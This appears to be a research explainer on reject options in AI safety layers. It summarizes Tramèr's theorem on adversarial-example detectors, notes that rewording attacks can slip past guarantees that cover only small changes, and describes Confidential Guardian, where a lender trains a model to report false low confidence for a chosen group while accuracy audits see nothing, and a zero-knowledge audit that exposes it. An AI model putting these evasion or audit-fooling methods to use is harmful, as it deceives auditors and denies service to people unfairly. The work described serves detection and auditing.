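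Researchers can use the theorem to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. One published detector reported 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9 on small photographs. If that were true, a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45 would also exist, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, and later work broke several of them. A safety layer should therefore be tested against attackers who know how it works and adapt to it.

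The search in step 2 would take far too long in practice, so a good detector could exist without giving anyone a usable classifier. Tramèr doubts that this makes good detectors easier to build, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. The best results with mathematical guarantees support this view. A detector reached 37% accuracy at one distance, and a classifier reached 39% at half that distance.

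The proof also requires a proper measure of distance, in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure for attacks that cover part of an image with a patch does not meet this condition. Attacks that reword a harmful request can change nearly every word while keeping the meaning, so a guarantee about small changes would hardly apply to such attacks.

Finally, the theorem counts every rejected ordinary input as an error. A safety layer can therefore become more robust without contradicting the theorem if its developer tolerates more false positives, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in biology. The layer then rejects more requests from legitimate users.

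### Can an operator use rejection to deny service?

The owner of a reject option may also misuse it. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Because turning them down openly could attract regulators, the lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a slow, demanding review, where many give up. The lender then appears cautious, with few outright refusals on record.

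Rabanser and colleagues show that a lender can train a model to report low confidence for a chosen group while keeping its predictions accurate. In a test on loan data, they targeted applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements, about 2% of the total. The model's accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the change and 93.7% after, so an accuracy audit would find nothing wrong.

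Calibration gives the manipulation away. The altered model aimed for about 60% confidence on people for whom it was right about 94% of the time. An auditor could look for such differences, but the lender may refuse to hand over its model, and could invent confidence scores if the auditor simply asked for them. *Confidential Guardian* addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else:

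1. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
2. The lender commits to one model, so that it can't swap in another during the audit.
3. The lender proves that this model produced the confidence score for each case.
4. The proof sorts the cases into ranges of confidence and compares average confidence with actual accuracy in each range.
5. The auditor learns only whether every difference is below an agreed limit.

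The check takes about 0.4 seconds per case for the loan model, or around seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For one of the image models, it takes 333 seconds per case, or nearly four days for 1,000 cases. Large language models are far bigger, so the method is currently practical only for small models.

The audit can also miss manipulation when the reference cases include too few people from the targeted group. Detection became less reliable as the researchers removed those people's cases. Such cases may be hard to find, because applicants the lender rejected never had the chance to show whether they would repay. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, since models can be badly calibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating one as a reason to investigate.

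A lender can pass the audit and still treat people unfairly. Its model can be genuinely uncertain about a group that was rare in its training data, while the lender makes that group's review needlessly slow. The audit also depends on known outcomes. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, but nobody can establish whether a blocked biology question would have led to harm, so the audit can't show that a misuse classifier rejects people for good reasons.
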